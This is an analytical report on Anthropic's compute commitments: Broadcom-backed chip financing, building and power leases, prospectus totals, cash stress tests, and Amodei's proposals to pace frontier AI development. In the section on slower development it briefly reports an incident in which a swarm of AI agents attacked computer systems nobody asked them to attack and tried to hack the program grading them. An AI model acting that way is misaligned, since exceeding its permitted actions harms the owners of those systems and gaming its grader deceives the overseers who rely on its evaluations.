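| Racks sell for | A1 and A2 investors lose | Broadcom loses | B investors lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| $32 billion | Nothing | Nothing | $2.5 billion |
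| $20 billion | Nothing | $10 billion | $4.5 billion |
| $0.5 billion | $0.5 billion | $29 billion | $4.5 billion |

The A1 and A2 investors lose money only if the racks bring in less than $1 billion or Broadcom can't keep its promise. In effect they are lending to Broadcom, so the 5.75 per cent rate reflects Broadcom's credit more than Anthropic's. The vehicle would never owe quite this much, because Anthropic's early payments reduce the debt while later racks are still arriving.

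Fluidstack would lose the income it uses to pay rent at all five sites, and Google would have to take over the leases where it had promised to. Those data centres would be full of idle TPUs, which Google could use better than almost any other company. At a building still under construction, Google's support would not have started, so the developer would have to find a new tenant. If it couldn't find one, its lenders would be left with an unfinished data centre.

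These arrangements would protect lenders well if Anthropic alone got into trouble, because a competitor would want the racks and the buildings. They leave lenders exposed to a fall in demand for AI across the whole industry, which is less likely than trouble at one young company but harder to escape. Broadcom and Google would then face claims from several deals at once, while their own AI sales shrank and used racks lost value.

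### Broadcom's $42 billion of notes

Broadcom has also agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, or written promises to pay later, in place of the quarterly fees that an Anthropic subsidiary owes it for leased equipment. The agreement took effect on 31 March 2026. Rijo reported that Anthropic can never draw this credit in cash, so it can't use it to pay salaries or another supplier.

A note normally carries 9 per cent interest a year, or 13 per cent if Anthropic issues it during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". Each quarter, Anthropic adds the interest to the amount it owes instead of paying it then, so later interest is charged on the larger amount.

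Suppose Anthropic issues a note for $1 billion. A quarter of 9 per cent is 2.25 per cent, so after three months it owes another $22.5 million. The next quarter's interest is 2.25 per cent of $1.0225 billion, or $23.0 million. After n quarters, the debt in billions of dollars is

1.0225ⁿ

and after 20 quarters it has reached about $1.56 billion.

| Years after issue | Owed at 9% | Owed at 13% |
|---|---|---|
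| 1 | $1.09 billion | $1.14 billion |
| 2 | $1.19 billion | $1.29 billion |
| 3 | $1.31 billion | $1.47 billion |
| 4 | $1.43 billion | $1.67 billion |
| 5 | $1.56 billion | $1.90 billion |

Five years, the length of the chip leases, is only an example here. A note due sooner costs less in total but gives Anthropic less time to repay it.

The notes are expensive credit, with an effective rate of 9.3 per cent a year after compounding, which is more than the B investors receive for the riskiest part of the chip loan. Anthropic has $131 billion on hand, so it has little reason to borrow on these terms while business is good. The notes are more useful as insurance. In a bad year, when Google could delay its promised investment, Anthropic could use them to keep Broadcom's machines running without spending cash. If Anthropic starts paying much of its rent with notes, that could be a warning sign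 for investors.

The notes would not help with the AI XPV lease, whose lenders need cash.

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the loan creates potential conflicts of interest, according to Dina (2026), in *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*. Broadcom would be selling Anthropic chips, lending it money to rent them and guaranteeing its debts to others. If Anthropic wanted to move work to AMD's chips, it would be taking business from a company to which it might owe tens of billions of dollars.

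Broadcom's exposure has kept growing. On 26 October, the day Anthropic published its prospectus, Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) described a second vehicle that will buy chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. Deliveries start in 2027 under the capacity agreement Broadcom announced earlier. The three banks are arranging the first-lien debt, which has first claim on the equipment, and Blackstone is committing money to the second-lien debt, which ranks behind it. Broadcom is providing "residual value support" equal to the first-lien debt. Such support usually means covering the shortfall if equipment turns out to be worth less than expected.

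At the first vehicle's price of roughly $34 billion per gigawatt, $63 billion would pay for a little under two gigawatts, about half of the 3.5 gigawatts in the April agreement. Anthropic therefore probably needs at least one more loan of this size. Broadcom's announcement doesn't give the size of the first-lien part. If it is the same share as the backstopped part of the first loan, it is about $55 billion. With the $29 billion backstop and the $42 billion of notes, Broadcom could be exposed to as much as $126 billion, three times what Mizuho expected it to earn from Anthropic in 2027. Broadcom is unlikely to face all three maximums at once, because the guarantees shrink as Anthropic pays its rent.

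### Buildings first, chips later

Anthropic Direct makes this way of getting capacity a general policy. The prospectus, as Global Data Center Hub quoted it, describes the strategy as "to secure data center capacity early while deferring larger accelerator investments". Anthropic's stated reason is that customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had, and that it has underestimated its needs before.

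Signing for the building before choosing the chips makes sense because buildings take longer to arrange and cost less than chips. By Epoch AI's figures, a company that has signed only for the building has committed to about a third of the total cost. It can choose the chips later, when it knows more about demand and prices.

In July 2026 TeraWulf disclosed that Anthropic would lease about 401 megawatts at a campus in Kentucky for 20 years, this time directly rather than through Fluidstack. Constellation Research put the lease at about $19 billion, or $950 million a year. TeraWulf is due to deliver the first part in the second half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028. If the chips for the whole campus came a year late, Anthropic could pay close to $1 billion in rent for empty halls.

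The Kentucky rent works out at $2.4 million per megawatt per year. If Anthropic's rent repays the first chip loan over five years at 6 per cent, the chips add about $8.2 million. Electricity adds about $0.6 million, bringing the estimated cost of leased capacity to around $11 million per megawatt per year. By comparison, Anthropic pays Nscale $16.3 million and SpaceX about $34 million. The estimate leaves out Fluidstack's fees and Anthropic's own engineers, and the sites differ, but the saving looks large enough to remain after allowing for these. This supports Anthropic's claim, reported by Forlini, that Anthropic Direct will bring "long-term economic advantages".

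In exchange for the lower price, Anthropic commits to 20-year building leases that it can't end on 90 days' notice. It also hasn't put off buying chips for long. Forlini reported five-year leases under the new approach with total rent of $125.2 billion before interest. Anthropic's chip leases usually run five years, so most of that money is probably for chips.

Anthropic's first Anthropic Direct data centre started operating in 2026. The prospectus names a Fluidstack subsidiary as a provider of development and operating services, so the site is probably one of the five. According to Epoch AI, the racks had begun to arrive by August. Anthropic therefore got at least some machines running roughly on schedule, which is quick for a project whose financing was still being arranged that spring.

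Theseus Infrastructure, the venture that Macquarie announced in August, is meant to provide more buildings. Its owners, Macquarie's funds and GIC, will supply most of the equity for each project. The partners disclosed no sites, sums or opening dates. Dina's headline is right that someone else pays for the data centres at the start, but Anthropic's rent has to cover the loan repayments and leave the owners a profit. Borrowing $1 billion at Lake Mariner's rate of 7.75 per cent and repaying it in equal instalments over 20 years costs about $100 million a year, or $2 billion in all.

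*Anthropic Can't Self-Fund Infrastructure Despite a $965 Billion Valuation* (Park, 2026), a machine-written article based on newspaper reports, describes another project, a 1.6-gigawatt campus in Hubbard, Texas, with a $15 billion financing package. It would be larger than all five Fluidstack sites together. In March the plan was for 612 megawatts and $5 billion. Google would guarantee the lease and the power contract and receive a fifth of the project. The developer, Nexus Data Centers, had little public record of building at this scale, and the parties were still negotiating in July.

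The Decoder's *Anthropic recruits ex-Google data center veterans to build its own AI infrastructure* pointed out that Google repeatedly acts as guarantor because Anthropic lacks a strong credit rating. Anthropic Direct is supposed to make Anthropic less dependent on its competitors, but several of the buildings exist because Google promised to cover the rent.

### Twenty-year power contracts

Payments under Anthropic's 20-year contracts for dedicated power and data centres rise every year, according to Global Data Center Hub. If they rose by 2.5 per cent a year, the last year's payment would be 60 per cent higher than the first. These contracts are also take-or-pay.

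Some of the planned sites will have their own gas-fired power stations, which can start running without waiting for the grid operator to build a new connection. Anthropic pays for the gas, and the contracts put no cap on the cost.

Anthropic's fuel bill is uncapped, but even a doubling of gas prices would add relatively little to the cost of its servers. A gas plant needs roughly seven million British thermal units (Btu) of gas to make a megawatt-hour, so supplying a gigawatt all year would take about 61 trillion Btu. If the price rose from $4 to $8 per million Btu, Anthropic would pay about $245 million more a year, or 3 per cent of Epoch AI's estimate for owning and running a gigawatt of servers.

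The length of the contracts is a bigger risk. If Anthropic wanted to leave a site in year eight, it might still owe 12 years of payments. Global Data Center Hub seems too pessimistic in arguing that a power plant built for one tenant gives lenders less to fall back on than chips do. A five-year-old chip may be nearly worthless, whereas a gas plant of the same age has decades of use left. But if the tenant left, the plant would need a grid connection or a new tenant next door, and a remote site might have neither.

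Anthropic needs Google's guarantee to lease a building, but in one case it is itself the guarantor. It has promised up to $500 million to back an American data centre operator's contract to buy power, which evidently improves the smaller company's credit.

### The pledge on electricity prices

Anthropic has publicly committed to cover the increases its data centres cause in consumers' electricity prices, including the cost of grid equipment needed to supply the centres. Large new users can raise other people's bills in two ways. A utility may build power lines and substations for them and spread the cost over all its customers. Their extra demand may also push up the market price of electricity.

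Suppose a 400-megawatt data centre needs $300 million of grid equipment, which the utility pays off over 20 years at $30 million a year. Spread over 500,000 households, that would add $60 a year to each household's bills. Suppose the new demand also raises the market price by $1 per megawatt-hour, and the utility's other customers buy ten million megawatt-hours a year. They would pay another $10 million a year. Anthropic would owe $40 million a year in total, a little over 1 per cent of the cost of owning and running 400 megawatts of servers.

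Keeping the pledge should therefore cost Anthropic little, which is a good reason to expect that it will try. But what it owes is hard to measure. A substation's cost is on an invoice, while the change in the market price has to be estimated, because bills also rise when a summer is hot, gas gets more expensive or another company opens a data centre nearby. Residents would have more reason to trust the result if a regulator did the calculation instead of Anthropic.

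On-site gas plants make this even harder. They reduce demand on the local grid, so the part of the pledge that is easiest to check may cost Anthropic little at those sites. But they compete for fuel with the power stations that supply everyone else. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counted 177 gigawatts of gas plants that developers across the United States plan to build for data centres. If even a third of them open, gas could become more expensive for households far from any data centre, and no one could tell how much of the increase Anthropic caused.

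Pollution is another ground for objecting, besides higher bills. Better Data Center Project estimated that supplying Anthropic with power could release 32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2028, counting both on-site plants and the grid. An efficient gas plant emits about 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, so nine gigawatts of gas power running all year would emit about that much. The estimate is plausible only if most of the capacity Anthropic has ordered arrives on time and runs mainly on fossil fuels. Compensating consumers for higher prices does not reduce these emissions or the exhaust from turbines near people's homes.

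## What the share prospectus shows about the commitments

Anthropic's minimum cloud payments, chip rents, building leases and power contracts total about $900 billion. The company left the total blank when it published its prospectus on 26 October 2026. A week later it filed an amendment that put the figure at about $895.4 billion, "substantially all of which is related to compute and infrastructure", as Rijo quoted it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reported that an amendment of 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion.

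Anthropic does not owe this money yet. Most of it is for capacity that suppliers still have to deliver, and the payments run until 2045. So the total matters less than how much falls due each year and whether Anthropic could pay it if sales were lower than expected.

### Why the published totals differ

Press reports that autumn gave totals as low as $518 billion. Part of the difference comes from growth in the contracts. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) summarized what Reuters had learned from a draft of the prospectus in late September. In that draft, the commitments to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Musk's xAI came to $337.0 billion. By 26 October they had reached $389.9 billion, mostly because of larger deals with xAI (now SpaceX) and Microsoft. A week later, a larger commitment to Google raised the sum to $396.7 billion.

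The rest of the difference comes from what each total counts.

| Total | Where it appeared | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $518 billion | Reuters, from the draft | Deals with six partners |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | Forlini, October | Probably includes an estimate for future TPU capacity |
| Up to $750 billion | Kahn, 26 October | $475 billion of cloud deals, plus chip leases |
| $895.4 billion | Amendment of 2 November | All purchase commitments and leases |
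| $900.9 billion | Amendment of 10 November | The same, updated |

Forlini's range spans $25 billion, as does Anthropic's estimate of $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity arriving from 2028 to 2031, so Forlini probably included that estimate. Kahn may have included it too. The $475 billion of cloud deals, $125.2 billion of five-year leases and $150 billion for the TPUs add up to $750.2 billion.

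Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) puts the estimated spending that Anthropic leaves out of its own total at $150 billion to $175 billion, so about $25 billion of it must be for things other than TPUs. Anthropic expects to spend more than $1 trillion when this spending is included.

At the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet begun. These were not yet on its balance sheet, because under American accounting rules a lease is added only when it begins. The November totals already include leases for sites that have yet to open, so adding the $321.4 billion to them would count leases twice.

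The $895.4 billion covers contracts signed "as of and after" 30 September, so it includes deals signed in October, after the quarter ended. Accounts differ by a month on when the $44.9 billion minimum commitment in the Microsoft contract ends, a minor discrepancy for a commitment of that size. Zinner, using the October filing, has it running through May 2033, while Sean, using the November amendment, has June.

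### When the payments fall due

Anthropic's schedule counts from 30 September 2026. The figures below come from the amendment of 2 November, with the yearly averages calculated from them.

| Period | Payments | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $69.8 billion |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | $447.9 billion | $30 billion |

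Anthropic was spending about $39 billion a year on compute and infrastructure at its third-quarter rate. Its commitments nearly double that spending in the first year and then raise it by another two thirds. Paying the estimated TPU cost evenly over the four years of delivery would add $31 billion to $38 billion a year, bringing the yearly total late in the decade to about $150 billion.

The low average after 2030 is misleading because payments will be much higher in the early 2030s than in the 2040s. The Google and Microsoft minimums end in 2033 and most chip leases last five years, so by the 2040s mostly long leases on buildings and power will remain.

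The 10 November update changed this schedule only slightly, adding $0.9 billion to the first year, $3.2 billion to the period up to the end of 2030 and $1.4 billion after that.

According to Radar Digital, about $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is in contracts that a party can terminate or that depend on conditions, such as the supplier obtaining financing, a site or regulatory approval. The remaining $681.6 billion has no such terms. Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion falls in the first year, so these terms would give Anthropic almost no relief if it ran into trouble soon.

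It might not give Anthropic much relief later either. Anthropic doesn't have to pay for a building if the supplier fails to finance it, but once a supplier has met the conditions of its contract, Anthropic would still be bound by that contract even if demand for Claude dropped.

The $4.3 billion looks too small to include the SpaceX agreements. Anthropic could end both by late May 2027, and rent at full capacity from then through September would be more than $12 billion. Anthropic may count that rent as firm because it can't give notice before January, in which case it could avoid at least $12 billion more in the first year than the figures indicate. Or it may count SpaceX rent only up to the earliest exit dates, in which case it will pay more than $69.8 billion if it keeps the machines.

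### Compute cost as a share of revenue

| Period | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $7.3 billion | 160% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | $8.9 billion | 55% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 58% |

Compute costs fell so far as a share of revenue because revenue outgrew the capacity Anthropic had ordered earlier. In the first half of 2025, according to Zinner, compute cost about twice what the company earned.

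The 55 per cent combines two very different quarters. Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $4.73 billion, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). Subtracting the second quarter's compute bill from the half-year total leaves about $3.3 billion of compute spending in the first quarter, or 70 per cent of that quarter's revenue. The share fell to 48 per cent in the second quarter and rose to 58 per cent in the third, when Anthropic rented a lot of expensive short-term capacity.

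Kahn reported Anthropic's claim that it earns more than two dollars for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. It earned $2.06 in the second quarter, but $1.83 over the first half as a whole and $1.72 in the third quarter. In the same article, Kahn reported that compute for research and development cost $9.7 billion in the first half, which is more than Anthropic's entire compute bill. The $9.7 billion is more likely the full cost of research, including salaries.

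Anthropic would need about $120 billion in revenue over the first 12 months, 77 per cent above the third-quarter rate, to keep the $69.8 billion due in that period to no more than 58 per cent of revenue.

### A year without growth

These figures let readers test whether Anthropic could survive a weak year. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it would total $67.8 billion over a year. That would probably be a small drop from the rate at the end of September, because revenue was rising during the quarter.

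Cash at the end of the year is then

C + R − D − X

where C is the cash and short-term investments Anthropic starts with, R is revenue, D is the payments due under its commitments, and X is its other costs. C was $131.9 billion on 30 September, made up of $95.6 billion in cash and $36.3 billion in short-term investments. D is $69.8 billion.

X must be calculated. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin was 15 per cent in the third quarter, so its adjusted costs were about $14.4 billion. Nolan explained that these exclude share-based pay and non-cash charges for donations. Compute accounted for $9.9 billion of the adjusted costs, leaving about $4.5 billion for salaries, marketing and everything else, or roughly $18.2 billion a year.

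Anthropic's net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter is unrelated to this. Most of it is a non-cash charge for a rise in the value of notes that can convert into shares.

| Revenue over the year | Revenue minus payments due | After other costs | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, at $67.8 billion | −$2.0 billion | −$20.2 billion | $111.7 billion |
| 30% lower, at $47.5 billion | −$22.3 billion | −$40.5 billion | $91.4 billion |
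| 50% lower, at $33.9 billion | −$35.9 billion | −$54.1 billion | $77.8 billion |
| None | −$69.8 billion | −$88.0 billion | $43.9 billion |

Even with no revenue, Anthropic could have made every payment for a year from the money it held before the share sale. It also had $14.8 billion of undrawn credit, which the test excludes because lenders often attach conditions that a company in trouble can't meet.

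The test leaves out the old Amazon loans that Anthropic still has to repay or convert, the equipment it buys itself, and any additional short-term rentals it may sign. It also leaves out the savings from a hiring stop, which would presumably follow if sales fell by half. None of these seems large enough to change the result for the first year.

The effect of a fall in revenue would depend on its cause, though. If customers used Claude less, Anthropic would have spare machines for research and could give up some short-term rentals. But the machines would be just as busy and earn less if Anthropic had to cut prices to keep customers. There are early signs of this pressure on prices. Nolan reported that price reductions in new model versions, together with contractual discounts, reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, or about 3.5 per cent of third-quarter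 sales.

### Customers who can leave

Kahn's criticism that Anthropic's costs are fixed while its customers can leave applies to most of the company's revenue. Businesses that pay by usage supplied about $13.1 billion of its $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026. The $10.8 billion of contracted revenue is about 15 per cent of what Anthropic has to pay in the first year alone, and some of that revenue may arrive after that year.

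Anthropic has also depended on a few large buyers. According to Dina, two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025. If they still had that share and both left, the loss would be close to the 30 per cent in the stress test. Their share may well have fallen as the business grew. In the 12 months to the end of September, about 250 customers each brought in more than $10 million, and more than 1,900 each brought in over $1 million.

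The simplest answer to Kahn is revenue growth. Anthropic needs about $88 billion of revenue to cover the first year's payments and its other costs without drawing on its cash. Revenue would reach that level if it grew 11 per cent a quarter, and it grew 47 per cent in the third quarter. Keeping compute at 58 per cent of revenue would require growth of about 24 per cent a quarter, roughly half the third-quarter rate. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that it expects growth to decline over time, but growth could slow a great deal before the first year's payments became difficult to cover.

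Customers have not been leaving so far. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 per cent at the end of September, which means that customers from a year earlier were together paying about nine times as much, counting those who had left as paying nothing. Total revenue grew about twelvefold over the same period, so if the measure covers all customers, about three quarters of revenue came from those who were already paying a year earlier.

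This is good evidence that customers find Claude useful, but weak evidence that they will keep spending this much. A company that increased its use ninefold within a year can reduce it just as fast without cancelling. The retention figures also cover the past year, when businesses across the economy were adopting coding agents.

Anthropic lists a more than fourfold gain in compute efficiency among the financial highlights on its investor page. If the same machines can serve more customers, each dollar of committed compute can support more revenue, as long as prices don't fall as quickly as costs.

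Exit rights are a weaker defence because they help mainly with the SpaceX agreements. The Google, Amazon and Microsoft minimums would still apply if demand fell, and Sean calculates that they make up 31 per cent of the $895.4 billion. The long leases on chips and buildings are also hard to leave.

### The November share sale

Anthropic's strongest reply is the money it has raised since. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that on 17 November the company planned to sell 825 million shares, including some belonging to existing holders, at $70 to $78 each, which would have raised up to $64.4 billion. The next day Anthropic (2026) priced a larger offering of 980 million shares at $83 each, worth $81.3 billion.

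That figure includes about $2.0 billion that went to existing shareholders selling their own shares. It leaves out the proceeds from another 147 million shares, which the banks handling the sale later used their option to buy from the company. When the sale closed on 20 November, Anthropic (2026) reported gross proceeds of $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company.

Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of non-voting shares privately, at the same price, to seven companies. AMD, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia supply its computing capacity or the chips in it. TSMC Partners belongs to TSMC, which manufactures most of those chips, and Micron makes memory. Anthropic is likely to pay much of the money back to these companies for compute, but it has already received the money, unlike the instalments that Google and Amazon have promised.

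Some of the $26.0 billion may replace money that Anthropic could have drawn from Google later, because buying shares alongside the offering can reduce Google's earlier promise of further funding by up to $10 billion. Anthropic did not announce how many shares each of the seven buyers bought, so the amount replaced, if any, is unclear.

The two sales brought Anthropic $117.6 billion before fees. That amount and the cash it held at the end of September total about $249.5 billion, more than three and a half times the payments due in the first year.

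### The test after the first year

The commitments become harder to meet from October 2027, when payments rise to an average of $116 billion a year. The next calculation extends the stress test to the end of 2030. It still assumes other costs of $18.2 billion a year and spreads payments evenly within each period.

| Revenue each year | Cash runs out without the share sales | Cash runs out with them |
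|---|---|---|
| Flat, at $67.8 billion | Mid-2029 | Not before 2031, with $13 billion left |
| 30% lower, at $47.5 billion | October 2028 | Early 2030 |

Payments will probably start below the average and rise, so in the three cases where the cash runs out, it would last somewhat longer than this. Total payments through the end of 2030 would be the same.

With the money from its share sales, Anthropic needs revenue to average about $65 billion a year to meet its listed commitments through 2030, slightly less than its annual rate in the third quarter. Without that money, it would have needed $92 billion a year. Anthropic signed most of its contracts before it could be sure of the proceeds from the November sale.

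If Anthropic pays three quarters of the TPU estimate by the end of 2030, the required average rises to between $87 billion and $91 billion a year, about a third above the third-quarter rate. Other costs will also grow if Anthropic keeps hiring. The calculation ends in 2030, when almost half of the $895.4 billion would still be unpaid. If Anthropic entered 2031 with no growth and $13 billion in the bank, it could not pay its bills for long.

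Selling more shares would be much harder in that situation. Investors paid $83 a share for a company whose revenue had grown twelvefold in a year, and they would pay far less for one whose sales hadn't grown in four years. The cash from November gives Anthropic time to cancel what it can, rent capacity to others or renegotiate, but the company still needs to grow.

### OpenAI on the same measures

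OpenAI's commitments are harder to determine. In November 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that they came to about $1.4 trillion over eight years, and that he expected annualized revenue to be above $20 billion at the end of that year. The commitments were about 70 times that revenue. Anthropic's $900.9 billion in commitments is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue.

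The comparison is unfair to OpenAI because its revenue has grown since. In August 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic's run-rate revenue had passed $65 billion and exceeded OpenAI's on the latest reported figures. If OpenAI's revenue was only slightly lower, $1.4 trillion would have been about 21 times that revenue.

OpenAI may have firm contracts for much less than Altman's figure. AIStockWire attributed 89 per cent of a $1.57 trillion total, or about $1.4 trillion, to OpenAI and Anthropic together. If $900.9 billion of that is Anthropic's, OpenAI's part is about $500 billion, or roughly eight times revenue of $65 billion. OpenAI's part would be larger if the count leaves out some of Anthropic's leases. Relative to revenue, Anthropic has committed less than OpenAI if Altman's figure is closer to the truth, but considerably more if the $500 billion estimate is.

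A total also can't show which company would cope better with a bad year. Repeating the stress test for OpenAI would require knowing its yearly payments, cash and rights to cancel contracts, but the cancellation terms of most of its contracts are not public.

Dario Amodei has warned about companies that would need $200 billion a year by 2027 or 2028. Anthropic's listed commitments are well below that, averaging $116 billion a year from October 2027. To pay them and its other costs without drawing on its cash, Anthropic would need about $134 billion of revenue a year, twice its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

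## Building capacity while calling for slower AI development

While Anthropic was signing contracts that will take until 2045 to pay off, its chief executive argued in September that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). One reason he gave was that AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer. The other was what he called the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the program grading them.

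Amodei wanted outside evaluators working inside each AI company, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators on its own, but the other two measures depended on other companies and governments.

Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, soon listed Anthropic's $500 billion of compute deals, its in-house chip team and its heavy use of compute to speed up AI research among his reasons for doubting the company. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. The compute deals only partly predated it. Anthropic's commitments to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX grew by more than $50 billion between a late-September draft of the prospectus and the version it filed on 26 October.

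Buying more machines does not in itself contradict the call for slower AI development, because a company can use them to serve more customers without improving its models any faster. But Anthropic uses most of its compute for research.

### The November proposals

Amodei (2026) outlined a US law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November. He opposes a general pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop building it if the company no longer believed that.

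The law would rest on five principles: assessing risks, testing and auditing models, placing evaluators inside companies, limiting the speed of recursive self-improvement, and slowing frontier development as a whole. In recursive self-improvement, AI builds better AI, which then does the same. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. The government could block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. States could pass stricter rules in most areas, and obeying the law would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it caused, according to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026).

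Anthropic also took several steps without waiting for a law, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). It postponed the start of pretraining for its next models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve their alignment and protect them better against theft. It paused the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting misuse improve. Dozens of technical staff had already moved to safety and security work, and more than 100 others are now moving. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any newly trained model that advances the frontier to help develop later models.

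Fourteen days is a small part of a development cycle. If a company trained a much stronger model every six months, a 14-day wait would still leave it about five and a half months to use each model to help build the next, while a 90-day wait would leave about three. Amodei called the shorter wait an experiment that Anthropic may extend.

### The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how the company will handle risks from its own models. In the amended prospectus of 2 November, Anthropic warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. On 10 November it filed another amendment saying it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) compared the filings in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*.

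The policy sets the threshold at double the pace of progress, meaning that one year brings as much progress as two would have without significant help from AI. AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so a company that doubled its pace only by hiring people and buying chips would not qualify. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even faster acceleration. Anthropic based its decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

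Outside evidence suggests the decision was reasonable. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's guess that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration. METR had access to Anthropic's unredacted August risk report, but the public can't see the forecasts behind the November decision.

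Meeting the threshold does not require Anthropic to stop training or cancel any capacity. Under the policy, the company plans to record critical AI development work and use AI to monitor for security threats and concerning behaviour by people and AI systems. It also plans ambitious security research, systematic alignment tests, better searches for ways around its safeguards, and externally reviewed risk reports. The policy recommends stronger measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

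Calvin objected that the current version of the policy had dropped Anthropic's earlier commitment to slow down or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. The change removed the rule most likely to conflict with the company's computing contracts.

### How closely capability follows compute

On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures suggesting that better models do not depend on compute alone. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that algorithmic progress, meaning better methods for getting results from the same machines, has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

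A training run of 10²⁶ operations is small for a company of Anthropic's size. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at most, and training might achieve 40 per cent of that, so the run would take about 69 million chip-hours. If OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's capacity at the end of 2025 is right, all of Anthropic's machines could have finished the run in a little over two days. At the price Anthropic first paid SpaceX, $5.27 per chip-hour, it would cost about $370 million, or less than 4 per cent of the company's compute bill for the third quarter of 2026.

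Information about how the rest of the compute is used is only partly public. Downing estimated that serving customers took less than a third of the compute bill in the first half of the year. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research compute in the week of 13 to 20 July, and research driven by AI about 12 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Neither breakdown separates final training runs from experiments. The figures for 10²⁶ operations suggest that experiments, abandoned attempts and the production of training data use much more compute than the final runs.

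Kaplan called compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. So capacity still influences capability, mostly by letting researchers try more ideas. Some ideas also need large machines to work well. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes small training runs 1.1 times as efficient and very large ones four times as efficient. A company without large machines might see only the small gain and drop the idea.

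Kaplan's figures cover only "most" of the models Anthropic has released, so the largest of them may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, as the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). The figures also do not cover models Anthropic has not released.

The figures also weaken the case for limiting AI by the size of training runs. Laws in California and New York use a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations to decide which models count as frontier models. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said this threshold could miss capable models. Since June, Anthropic has recommended lowering it to 10²⁵. McCandlish expects that this would affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes Anthropic trains more efficiently (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

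Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a different limit based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan objected that loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had the same loss, but their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index rose from 130 to 140.5, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Kaplan also warned that a cap would push companies to apply more reinforcement learning to smaller models. The companies would then use their machines for a different kind of training instead of leaving them idle.

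### Whether the commitments weaken restraint

Several critics doubt that a company with Anthropic's incentives can set its own pace. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the industry should police itself, noting that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei warned about and preparing to sell shares. In October Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone. He also took it to mean that the company would lose to rivals unless it achieved recursive self-improvement, which Amodei's speed limit is meant to restrain.

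This report infers the role of compute contracts in this, which these critics do not set out in full. Anthropic owes most of the payments whether or not it uses the capacity. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, stressed that the money has to come from end customers, who can leave for a better model. Each new contract would therefore make it more expensive for Anthropic to hold a model back.

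The payments are large enough to make this plausible. They average about $8 billion every six weeks over the first year and about $13 billion from October 2027. A delay would waste that much only if every machine stood idle. The January delay postpones one kind of work, so other research and customer requests can use the machines. The 14-day wait would waste even less, since Anthropic can keep using older models for its research.

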